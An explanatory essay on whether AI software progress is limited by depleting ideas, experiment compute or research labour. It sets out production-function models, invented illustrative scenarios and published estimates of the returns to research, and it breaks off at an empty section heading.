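# How to tell whether AI software progress is limited by ideas, compute or researchers

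## Three possible limits on AI software progress

AI software progress is improvement in artificial-intelligence systems that comes from better algorithms and training data. The other main way to improve a model is to use more training compute, meaning more computation in the final training run. AI companies have done both at once, so new models usually improve for both reasons, and a definition is needed to separate the two effects.

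Researchers usually measure software progress by the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of that compute, so if the requirement halves, A doubles. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better software cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's score at predicting text by a factor of 700, so by this measure A rose 700-fold. A lab can use such a gain to reach the same capability with less compute, or to train a better model with the same compute. Researchers call A multiplied by training compute "effective compute". A lab that kept its 2019 methods would need 700 times as much training compute to get the same effective compute as a lab using 2026 methods.

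The measure has some flaws. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Some changes in method also reduce compute by a larger factor in larger training runs, so a 700-fold gain at GPT-2's level may not hold for the largest current models.

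### What a lab puts into research

Before a model's final training run, companies run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). About a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute went to the final runs of released models. Experiment compute, written K, is the computation a lab uses to test ideas outside those final runs.

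Labs need compute to test ideas on larger models because small tests can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale" (quoted by Ho).

Research labour, L, is the thinking, coding and judgement that go into research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of work inside the company, says that researchers design improvements, write evaluations to judge the models, build the infrastructure for testing at scale, catch bugs during training and merge successful ideas into a core training run. AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, do a growing share of this work, and their effort also counts towards L.

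The word "compute" is ambiguous because AI systems that do research also run on chips. A chip supplies labour when it runs an AI researcher, and experiment compute when it trains a test model to check that researcher's idea. Tadepalli (2026) models only the use of chips for labour in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and warns that the results therefore cannot show whether a shortage of experiments would stop progress.

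### The three explanations

Suppose a lab finds that each year's software progress costs more than the last. One explanation is depletion: good ideas are running out, or at least getting harder to find. A lab can make each discovery only once, and it tends to make the easy ones first. Tadepalli's examples are the removal of duplicated text from web data and the correction of the balance between model size and amount of training data. Both brought large gains, and neither is available a second time. Other fields show the same pattern. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, steady progress has required more and more research labour, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

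Compute may also be the bottleneck, when a lab has ideas but lacks the compute to test them. Extra researchers then add little because they are all waiting for the same chips. How much this limits progress depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) sets out the disagreement. Extra researchers might design experiments more carefully, pick the promising ones and use small runs to plan the large ones. Sceptics reply that every idea must eventually pass a test that takes a lot of compute.

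When labour is the limit, the lab has chips but too few people who can use them well, so additional experiment compute goes into poorly chosen or poorly analysed experiments. AI agents relieve this shortage only if they can do the scarce part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that agents lack "taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. If so, human judgement would stay scarce however much code the agents wrote.

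A lab can suffer from more than one of these at a time.

### One equation for all three

Economists describe research with a production function, an equation that turns research inputs into a rate of progress. The version most common in this debate descends from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones:

**growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · F(K, L)^λ**

The growth rate is proportional, so 0.5 means A is rising at 50% a year. F(K, L) is research effort, a single number that combines experiment compute and labour. θ (theta) is a constant that sets the general productivity of research.

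The exponents are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. When the output is a power of the input, the elasticity equals the exponent.

β (beta) measures depletion. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth that a given research effort produces. If β is 0.5, a doubling of A cuts that growth by about 30%, and at β = 0 ideas are no harder to find than before.

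λ (lambda) measures the loss from working in parallel. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the speed. At λ = 0.5 it takes four times the effort to go twice as fast, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another and some valuable work has to happen in sequence. This loss depends on how much effort goes in at once, whereas depletion depends on how far the field has already come.

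Many papers, including Whitfill and Wu's, write the equation for the absolute increase in A instead of its growth rate. The exponent on A is then φ (phi), which equals 1 − β. A φ of 1 means no depletion, and a φ below 1 means that ideas are getting harder to find.

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, or r. When A grows at a steady rate, the slowdown from depletion (β times the growth rate of A) exactly cancels the boost from rising effort (λ times the growth rate of F), so A grows r times as fast as effort. With r = 2, each doubling of research effort eventually brings two doublings of efficiency, and with r = 0.5 it brings half a doubling. An r above 1 is the usual condition for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI research by AI keeps speeding up on a fixed stock of chips.

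Published values of r do not all refer to the same input. Chan and colleagues count only growth in labour, with compute roughly constant, and note that this gives a lower r than counting all inputs would.

### How compute and labour combine

The parameter β represents depletion. The other two explanations concern F, and some models rule one of them out by omitting an input. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an equation of this kind for technology in general, but its only input is the number of researchers, so it cannot represent a compute bottleneck. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use experiment compute as the only input in their main model and add labour in an extension. Either simplification may suit its purpose.

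With both inputs present, the simplest choice is the Cobb-Douglas form:

**F = K^γ · L^(1−γ)**

Here γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, is the elasticity of effort with respect to compute, and 1 − γ is the elasticity with respect to labour. Both stay the same whatever the ratio of compute to labour. If γ is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour alone raises effort tenfold, even when the lab has hardly any chips per researcher.

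The constant-elasticity-of-substitution form, or CES, drops that assumption:

**F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))**

The new symbol σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If chips become 10% cheaper relative to researchers, and a lab minimizing its costs responds by using about 5% more compute per researcher, then σ is about 0.5. When σ = 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

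A small calculation brings out how much depends on σ. Let γ be 0.5, start with one unit each of compute and labour, and then multiply the labour alone. Research effort rises by these factors:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

At σ = 0.5, effort can never exceed 2, however much the lab spends on people. Effort has a ceiling of this kind whenever σ is below 1, but not otherwise.

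The formula treats the two inputs alike, so increasing compute while holding labour constant would produce the same table. A σ below 1 therefore allows for either a compute bottleneck or a labour bottleneck. A lab is limited by whichever input it is short of, and that can change within a few years. Identifying a lab's bottleneck requires knowing both σ and its current mix of compute and labour.

There is also some dispute over what should go into F. Whitfill and Wu first try raw experiment compute, then replace it with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning tests at a scale close to that of the largest current models. A lab whose experiment compute equals the compute of its main training run can run one full-scale test. If it can learn as much from runs a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand. On this second view, each experiment needs more compute as frontier models grow,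 so a lab can buy many more chips without being able to run more near-frontier experiments. Better algorithms do not help, since they increase the effective compute of the training run and the experiments by the same factor.

L measures all research labour in one unit, so enough weak researchers equal any strong one. Tadepalli objects that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If the assumption is false, a lab can have many researchers and still be limited by labour.

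### What spending reveals

People outside a lab can't observe these elasticities directly, but they can infer something about them from the lab's budget. A lab that minimises its costs will move money between chips and staff until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research effort. The price of each input is then proportional to the effort that one more unit of it would add. Multiplying both by the quantity the lab buys shows that its spending on each input is proportional to that input's elasticity. If F has constant returns to scale, so that doubling both inputs doubles the effort, the elasticities add up to 1 and each equals that input's share of the budget.

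Under the cost-share rule, if a lab spends 70% of its research budget on experiment compute and 30% on researchers, 1% more compute would add 0.7% to its research effort, and 1% more researchers would add 0.3%.

The rule assumes that the lab divides its budget optimally. Cunningham and colleagues accept that labs may not optimise perfectly, but argue that the budget shares are still informative because they reflect what a lab believes about the value of each input. The rule also gives only the effect of a small change from the present mix of inputs, and the elasticities change with the mix unless σ is exactly 1. In the σ = 0.5 row of the table, the elasticity to labour falls from 0.5 to about 0.01 once labour has grown a hundredfold, and a budget from before that growth would not reveal this fall.

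### Why the diagnosis matters

AI can multiply research labour much faster than anyone can multiply chips. Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its staff worked. By mid-August, OpenAI reports, they supplied 3.1 workdays for every human workday, though an agent's workday may be worth much less than a person's. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI researchers cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. New chips depend on manufacturing and construction that take years, and even Anthropic's compute budget grows only about fourfold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Epoch AI, 2026). L will therefore probably rise enormously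 while K lags far behind, which is roughly the right-hand column of the table. If labour limits progress today, software could then improve far faster, at least until experiments became the limit. If compute is already the bottleneck, most of the new researchers would have little to do. Under depletion, they would bring a burst of progress that would fade unless better software added to the research workforce faster than ideas became harder to find.

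## What each explanation predicts, and why steady growth hides the difference

Telling the three explanations apart requires estimating depletion (β) separately from how compute and labour combine in F. This is hard because AI progress has been so smooth. As far as anyone can measure, algorithmic efficiency has grown at a roughly steady rate while labs' compute and staff have multiplied year after year, a pattern that fits all three explanations.

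### What a steady trend reveals

Start with a single research input, F. When A grows at a steady rate, depletion exactly cancels the boost from rising effort. With g_A and g_F as the growth rates of A and F, this means that

**λ · g_F = β · g_A, so λ/β = g_A/g_F**

Suppose that A and F both triple every year. Then λ/β is 1, and past growth would look the same whether β and λ were both 0.1, both 1 or both 3. But if F stopped growing, A would rise over the next year by a factor of 2.8 with both at 0.1, 2.1 with both at 1, and 1.6 with both at 3.

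Treating compute and labour as separate inputs makes the problem worse. In the Cobb-Douglas form, g_F is γ · g_K + (1 − γ) · g_L, so a steady trend gives one equation for three unknowns (β, λ and γ). Estimating all three requires outside information, such as lab budgets.

Real data are never perfectly smooth, and the wobbles contain some information. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods for fitting this kind of equation, work out how much. In logarithms the equation becomes roughly a linear regression:

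**log(growth rate of A) = log θ − β · log A + λ · log F**

A regression can separate β from λ only by using periods when A was unusually high or low for the amount of F. If log A and log F have a correlation of ρ, only a share 1 − ρ² of the variation in one is independent of the other. Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the effective sample shrinks by the same factor:

**effective observations = actual observations × (1 − ρ²)**

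At a correlation of 0.9, a sample of 67 is worth about 13 independent observations. At 0.99 it is worth about one.

Erdil and colleagues examine yearly US figures for productivity and the number of researchers from 1948 to 2014, and find a correlation (ρ) of 0.974 between the two series. The factor 1 − ρ² is then about 0.05, which reduces roughly 67 observations to the equivalent of about 3. The equation has three unknown parameters even before it allows for noise.

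Their fitted values support this. They estimate β at 5.4 with a standard error of 2.5, and λ at 1.3 with a standard error of 0.8. The ratio λ/β is much more precise, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, provided that λ is positive. That condition comes more from common sense than from the data. Two-thirds of a century of good national statistics were not enough to firmly establish that the measured research input had any effect, and λ came out negative in 6 of 100 repeated fits, which would mean that research slows progress.

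AI has a much shorter record. At the same correlation, ten yearly observations would be worth about half of one. But there is no reliable yearly series. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, have only an average growth rate for AI software, so they have to assume that progress was constant. They conclude that they can't estimate the separate exponents well from the data, but hope to estimate the ratio reasonably well. This ratio, r, is the returns to research, and it is useful for forecasting but doesn't identify the bottleneck.

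### Three worlds with the same history

Three invented worlds show how differently the same trend can continue. In each, A, experiment compute K, research labour L and training compute T all start at 1 and triple every year. These rates are plausible, since Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency, staff and compute triple in a rough calibration of their model. A quantity that triples every year has a continuous growth rate of 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3), so 1.10 is the constant in each equation below.

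World 1 is the depletion world. Compute and labour both matter, in a balanced mix, but ideas get harder to find. Here β = λ = 1 and F = K^(2/3) · L^(1/3):

**growth rate of A = 1.10 · K^(2/3) · L^(1/3) / A**

World 2 is the experiment-limited world. Ideas are no harder to find than before (β = 0), and progress depends only on how many near-frontier experiments the lab can run. That number is proportional to experiment compute divided by training compute:

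**growth rate of A = 1.10 · K / T**

World 3 is the labour-limited world. Extra chips do nothing, because there are too few researchers to use them. Again β = λ = 1, but now F = L:

**growth rate of A = 1.10 · L / A**

The labour-limited world also has depletion. Without it, progress would accelerate as labour tripled every year. Any explanation of steady progress from rising effort needs something to offset the rise. In Worlds 1 and 3 the offset is depletion, and in World 2 it is the growing amount of compute each experiment needs.

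In every world the top and bottom of the fraction triple together, so A keeps growing at 1.10. Someone with perfect records of A, K, L and T could not tell which world the records came from. The worlds come apart only when something leaves the trend:

| Change | World 1: depletion | World 2: experiment-limited | World 3: labour-limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: rise in A after one year | 3-fold | 3-fold | 3-fold |
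| All inputs freeze: rise in A after one year | 2.1-fold | 3-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Labour suddenly rises tenfold: initial speed of progress | 2.15 times | 1 time (no change) | 10 times |
| Experiment compute suddenly rises tenfold: initial speed of progress | 4.6 times | up to 10 times | 1 time (no change) |

If inputs are frozen, the growth rate in the depletion world is 1.10/A, which falls as A rises, so A gains 1.10 every year. It reaches 2.1 after one year and 3.2 after two, when the old trend would have taken it to 9. The arithmetic is the same in the labour-limited world. In the experiment-limited world, K/T stays at 1, so A keeps tripling every year.

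The two predictions diverge slowly. Three months into a freeze, A would be 1.27 in the depletion world and 1.32 in the experiment-limited world, a difference of about 3%. Nobody measures algorithmic efficiency that precisely, so a brief chip shortage or hiring pause would reveal very little about depletion.

The sudden increases work faster, but an observer has to measure their effects early. In the labour-limited world, a tenfold increase in labour initially makes progress 10 times as fast. The burst of discoveries then uses up the easy ideas, and the speed-up halves within about five weeks. After a year, with all inputs growing at their usual pace again, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as normal. In the depletion world, the speed-up falls from 2.15 times to about 1.2 times over the same year. The level of A stays above its old trend in both cases, but a yearly average of the growth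 rate would obscure the initial response.

In the experiment-limited world, by contrast, the speed-up from tenfold experiment compute lasts as long as the lab can run ten times as many near-frontier experiments as before. Taken literally, the equation implies that A would rise 59,000-fold in a year. No real lab could achieve this, because people or AI agents would have to design and interpret the extra experiments and would soon become the limit. This is why the table lists "up to 10".

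### Why expensive experiments look like depletion

In the experiment-limited world, good ideas are not running out, but a standard analysis would find strong signs that they are. Suppose a lab has enough compute for ten full-scale tests this year, and one in ten succeeds. Next year it has three times the experiment compute, but its frontier model takes three times as much compute to train, and so does each full-scale test. The lab can still run only ten tests, and one succeeds. An outsider sees three times the effort produce the same progress and concludes that good ideas are running out, even though the success rate has not changed.

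The usual evidence for depletion is a fall in research productivity. *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. It finds that across many industries and products, research effort has risen substantially while research productivity has fallen sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A similar calculation for the experiment-limited world would show research productivity falling by two-thirds every year. Such a fall doesn't show that ideas are scarcer, though it is real and should worry a planner who has to pay for the research.

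Growth economists have argued over a very similar puzzle. After the early 1950s the number of US scientists and engineers in research and development grew more than fivefold, with no increase in the growth rate of productivity. Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, compare two explanations. "Semi-endogenous" theory holds that new knowledge gets harder to produce as knowledge accumulates, which is depletion. "Schumpeterian" theory holds that a growing economy has more and more kinds of product, so its researchers spread themselves more thinly. In the notation used here:

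**growth rate of productivity = θ · (X/Q)^λ**

X is research input and Q is the variety of products. Replacing X with experiment compute and Q with training compute gives the equation for the experiment-limited world.

Both theories fit steady growth from rising effort, so Ha and Howitt look for a break in the trend. The growth rate of research labour fell by more than two-thirds after 1953. If the depletion theory were right, productivity growth should eventually have fallen too, but it did not. R&D spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of US GDP every year from 1957 to 2000, and under the Schumpeterian theory a constant share is enough to keep productivity growing steadily. Ha and Howitt conclude that the evidence favours the Schumpeterian theory.

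In Ha and Howitt's equations, the expected fall in productivity growth is slow if β is small, so testing half a century of data may rule out strong depletion but not mild depletion. Other economists have run related tests and concluded in favour of the semi-endogenous theory.

The difference should show up sooner in AI, because its inputs grow so much faster. In the compute-only model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a change in the growth rate of compute eventually changes the growth rate of A in proportion, and half of that adjustment happens within months. If the growth rates of K, L and T all halved in the invented depletion world, the growth rate of A would fall towards half its old value, completing about 60% of the fall within a year. In the experiment-limited world, A would keep tripling, because the growth of experiments and training runs would slow together.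 New models would still improve more slowly because they would have less training compute, so an observer would need to separate the effect of training compute from that of A before drawing any conclusion about A.

A cleaner test would hold the size of frontier models fixed while experiment compute kept growing. In the depletion and labour-limited worlds, A would triple as usual, because T does not appear in their equations. In the experiment-limited world, the number of possible near-frontier experiments would triple over the year, and A would grow by a factor of up to 7.4. A lab would come close to running this test if it paused the growth of its training runs for a year or two but kept buying chips for research.

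So far nobody has shown which description is right. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether the need for experiment compute rises with training compute, and list this among the main weaknesses of existing estimates of σ. They also note that estimates of training compute have been uncertain for models released since 2024, which is a problem because tracking K/T requires knowing T.

### Signatures that could separate the explanations

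The table below lists five kinds of observation and what each explanation would lead one to expect.

| Observation | Depletion, with balanced inputs | Near-frontier experiments as the limit | Labour as the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour jumps, compute stays the same | Partial speed-up, which fades | Little or no change | Large speed-up, which fades if ideas also deplete |
| Experiment compute jumps, frontier models stay the same size | Partial speed-up, which fades | Large speed-up, which lasts until labour runs short | Little or no change |
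| All inputs stop growing | Progress slows gradually | Progress continues at the same rate | Progress slows gradually if ideas also deplete |
| Computation gets cheaper relative to wages | Depletion has no effect on spending shares | Compute's share rises if training runs grow fast enough to make each experiment dearer | Compute's share falls |
| Compute used per innovation, over many years | Rises, because each success takes more tests | Rises, because each test is larger | Rises, because compute outgrows the labour available to use it |

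The first two observations separate the explanations best, but only when used together. A jump in labour alone is ambiguous because of λ, which reflects the loss from working in parallel. In a labour-limited lab with λ = 1/3, ten times the labour makes progress 2.15 times as fast, the same as in the depletion world. A jump in compute would then distinguish the two, because it would speed up progress in the depletion world but not in the labour-limited lab.

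Clean jumps are rare, because labs usually hire people and buy chips at the same time. AI agents add a huge amount of labour without a matching increase in chips, but their arrival isn't a clean jump either, because they need chips to run on. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference (running models to write code) had grown 100-fold in six months. If progress failed to speed up after such a change, experiments might be the bottleneck, but the agents might also lack research taste or have displaced some useful experiments.

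Labs could create the jumps on purpose by giving research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. As a much cheaper substitute, they propose asking research managers how much progress they would make, relative to now, with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. The correct answers would be 1.26, 1.59 and 2 times in the depletion world; 1, 2 and 2 in the experiment-limited world with frontier models held at the same size; and 2, 1 and 2 in the labour-limited world. The third question doesn't distinguish between these worlds, but it measures λ. If doubling both inputs would bring only 1.4 times the progress, λ is about 0.5, and the other two answers need reinterpreting. Managers' guesses could be wrong, particularly about changes they have never seen.

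A freeze can reveal depletion but not whether compute or labour is the scarcer input, since Worlds 1 and 3 respond identically. Its results would also arrive late, because published models reflect research done months earlier. The researcher Tom Davidson suggests that each increase in hardware may have made new easy discoveries possible, because some algorithms work only at the new scale. A freeze would end that supply, so progress could slow sharply even if there had been no sign of depletion while hardware was growing. A forecast of progress on a fixed stock of chips should include all of this slowdown, but an estimate of the past β based on it would be too high.

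Spending shares give evidence about σ, the elasticity of substitution, but not about depletion, which lowers the value of compute and labour by the same proportion. Suppose a lab splits its research budget equally between the two, and the price of computation then halves relative to wages. The lab's cheapest plan cuts compute's share to 41% if σ is 0.5, keeps it at 50% if σ is 1, and raises it to 67% if σ is 2. So a rising compute share seems to show that the inputs replace each other easily, which would make a compute bottleneck unlikely.

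The conclusion reverses if the lab needs near-frontier experiments. If training compute triples while the price of computation halves, a full-scale test costs 1.5 times as much as before. With σ at 0.5, compute's share rises to 55%, because the lab has to spend more on experiments it can't do without. A growing compute share is therefore consistent with both easy substitution and a severe bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu ran into this problem. The same data from four labs implied easy substitution when they used raw compute, and almost none when they used near-frontier experiments.

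Compute per innovation, as measured so far, is the least useful of the five. In all three invented worlds, experiment compute triples each year while progress stays constant, so the compute behind each unit of progress triples too. In real data, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) finds that compute per innovation in pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that took a negligible amount. Researchers may have needed more compute, or they may only have had more and used it.

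Better records could make this signature informative. If ideas are being depleted, each success should take more attempts. If near-frontier experiments are the limit, the number of attempts should stay the same while each one gets larger. Barnett's figures come from the experiments reported in the papers that introduced each innovation, so they leave out most failed attempts and often the later tests at larger scale. Distinguishing the two explanations requires data on both. A labour-limited lab might also use more compute per innovation without needing it, and the only way to check this is to see whether researchers with less compute find the same things.

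Real labs probably face some mixture of all three limits. The pure cases can't be literally true, because a cost-minimising lab would hire nobody in the experiment-limited world and would buy no chips for experiments in the labour-limited one, whereas actual labs pay heavily for both. Depletion and expensive experiments can also coexist. Let m be the percentage by which a useful experiment grows when the frontier training run grows by 1%. With λ = 1 and labour left out for simplicity, the equation becomes

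**growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · K / T^m**

If A, K and T all triple every year, growth is steady whenever β + m = 1. The trend therefore fits full depletion with experiments of constant size (β = 1, m = 0), no depletion with experiments that grow as fast as the frontier (β = 0, m = 1), and every combination in between equally well. In a one-year freeze, A would rise 2.1-fold under full depletion, 2.4-fold at the midpoint (β = m = 0.5) and 3-fold with no depletion. Telling these apart would take a far better measure of A than anyone has now, because the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect for its ordinary yearly growth range from 1.5-fold, for pretraining at small scale, to tenfold.

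## Estimates from growth rates of research inputs and outputs

When growth is steady, r, the returns to research, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Two growth rates are therefore enough for a rough estimate, but much of the disagreement about r comes from different choices about what to count as research input.

### The US economy, chips and crops

The usual starting point is the work of Bloom and colleagues, who measure efficiency across the whole US economy by total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and capital do not explain. They measure research input by the "effective number of researchers", which is spending on research and development divided by a researcher's wage. In an example from Clancy (2023), *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence*, written for the OECD, an industry that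 spends $20 million a year when scientists earn $20,000 has 1,000 effective researchers, even if half the money goes on equipment. Because the measure combines labour with everything else that research needs, a low r cannot show which of them was scarce.

From 1948 to 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year and the effective number of researchers by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues instead compare research productivity early and late in the record, assuming that λ is 1, and get a β of about 3.1 and an r of 0.32. At an r of 0.32, doubling the economy's productivity takes almost nine times the research effort.

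Individual industries vary widely around this figure, as two of Bloom and colleagues' cases, summarised in an essay in the magazine Asterisk, show. The density of computer chips grew by a steady 35% a year between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, or about 7% a year, which implies an r of about 5. US crop yields grew by 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009 while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop, which implies an r of only 0.2 to 0.3. Ideas got harder to find in both industries, in the sense that β was above zero, but chip density still doubled about five times for every doubling of research effort. So r can be above 1, the usual threshold for a software intelligence explosion, even when ideas are getting harder to find.

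Erdil and colleagues refit the same data and got a similar r of about 0.25. They could not reject the hypothesis that research input had no effect at all (λ = 0) at the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.13). This also weakens the case for depletion. If rising effort did not boost productivity growth, depletion had no boost to cancel, and flat growth would not be a sign that ideas were getting harder to find.

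Few people believe that research has no effect on productivity, so the more likely explanation is that the data are too noisy or that this measure of research is poor. Either way, the argument for depletion in the US series depends on an assumption about λ that the series can't support.

### Stockfish, where the parameters come apart

Erdil and colleagues could not separate β from λ in the US data, but they had more success with Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers propose changes and test them on Fishtest, a distributed testing platform. The output measure is the efficiency implied by the program's Elo rating, a standard score of playing strength. A gain of about 99 points counts as a doubling of efficiency, because running the program on hardware twice as fast would raise its rating by roughly that much. The input is the number of Fishtest tests completed per day.

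The record contains 255 observations of efficiency, and the number of tests did not move in step with it. That makes it possible to estimate both exponents:

| | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β (depletion) | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ (response to more tests) | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 |

With these values, doubling efficiency slows further progress by 28% at the same rate of testing, and running ten times as many tests makes progress about 2.5 times as fast. The evidence against the hypothesis that testing has no effect is much stronger here than in the US data, with a p-value of 0.004. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80% of the data, with and without testing, and predicted the rest. The predictions were modestly better with testing included.

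The input here is effectively experiment compute, so the positive λ suggests that experiments helped to set the pace of progress. Because the input is measured as a number of tests, the positive β means that successive gains took more tests, rather than more resources per test. This makes it one of the few direct signs of depletion in software.

The estimate has two weaknesses. The model has no measure of labour, so if more developers joined when testing increased, λ includes their contribution. People may also have run more tests when the project looked promising, in which case testing and progress would each have caused the other. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this but did not find one.

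Stockfish also shows that simply dividing one growth rate by the other can greatly overestimate r. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value. The 55% included a burst of early gains that could not last. The fitted equation implies that if testing kept growing at 23% a year, efficiency growth would eventually settle at about 19%. Near that steady rate, the speed of adjustment is λ times the growth rate of testing, or about 9% a year, so it takes almost eight years to close half of any remaining gap between actual and steady growth.

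This problem should be smaller for AI labs, whose inputs grow much faster. If λ were the same as for Stockfish and research effort grew about threefold a year, half the gap would close in about 18 months. A jump in the rate of progress within the past year or two could still distort the result.

### Other kinds of software

Most software has no detailed record of progress, only an average rate over a decade or two. Erdil and colleagues combined these averages for four fields with the number of researchers publishing in each. One average can't determine several unknowns, so they used a Bayesian method, which starts with a wide range of possible values and narrows it using the data. Their starting range for r was 0.03 to 37.5.

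| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | r by simple division | Bayesian r (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |

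Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. Its row refers to the amount of experience needed, not the compute. SAT solvers check whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming is a method of optimisation.

All four central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and the SAT solver data are the weakest. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers by combining the usual two-year doubling of hardware performance with a paper's abstract, which said that algorithms had had at least as much impact as hardware. The individual exponents are still very uncertain. For computer vision, the interval for β runs from 0.2 to 4.1 and the interval for λ from 0.3 to 6.0.

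Ho and Whitfill applied the same method to language models, using the number of papers on natural language processing and deep learning as the research input. Their central estimate was higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning, and the whole 90% interval was above 1. They still consider the result shaky, partly because a count of papers does not measure the compute used in the research.

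### An estimate from one lab

They therefore made a second estimate from the inputs of one company, OpenAI, between 2022 and 2025. Its compute spending grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year, which is about 3.7-fold, and its staff at 0.85, or 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill gave compute a weight of 0.67 in research effort, based on its share of the research budget, and took 1.1, or threefold a year, as the growth rate of efficiency. With the Cobb-Douglas form, these figures give:

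**r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96**

So when compute and staff both grew, each doubling of research effort brought roughly one doubling of efficiency. On a fixed stock of chips, however, only labour would grow. It has a weight of about a third, so the relevant figure for a software intelligence explosion is a third as large:

**r with compute fixed = 0.33 × 0.96 ≈ 0.32**

Ho and Whitfill note that the same correction would bring all their estimates below 1, including the ones based on papers. The growth rate of efficiency is very uncertain, but r with compute fixed stays between about 0.1 and 0.7 across the range of 1.5-fold to tenfold a year that Cunningham and colleagues collected. With these input growth rates and weights, efficiency would have to improve more than 30-fold a year to bring r above 1.

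Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, are more optimistic about the returns. They define r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of total research effort to date. Under steady exponential growth, using current effort instead gives the same r, because total and current effort grow at the same rate. They start from Erdil and colleagues' estimates and add an estimate for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the numbers of US programmers and computer-science graduates grew by about 7% a year, giving an r of about 4. They warn that this figure should be treated with especially great caution.

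They then adjust for progress that training efficiency doesn't measure. Improvements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better supporting software, might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities might raise it by another factor of two. With these adjustments, their best guess for r is 1 to 4. The adjustments are judgements, and they are too large if the measure of research input leaves out the work that produced the extra gains.

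Eth and Davidson then cut their range for r to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of hardware, because past researchers had ever more compute for experiments. That growth may also have kept easy discoveries available, as Davidson suggests. They reduce r by only about half because they expect AI researchers to work around the shortage of compute. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and small runs can sometimes replace large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also turn to methods that need few large experiments, such as better prompting.

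Their estimate of 0.5 to 2 and Ho and Whitfill's 0.32 therefore differ because they make different assumptions about how much progress to count as output and how far labour can make up for a shortage of compute. Historical growth rates do little to settle either question. The argument that efficient software lets experiments use less compute fails if researchers need to run experiments at near-frontier scale, because those experiments grow along with the models.

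### Spillovers, missing compute and weaker researchers

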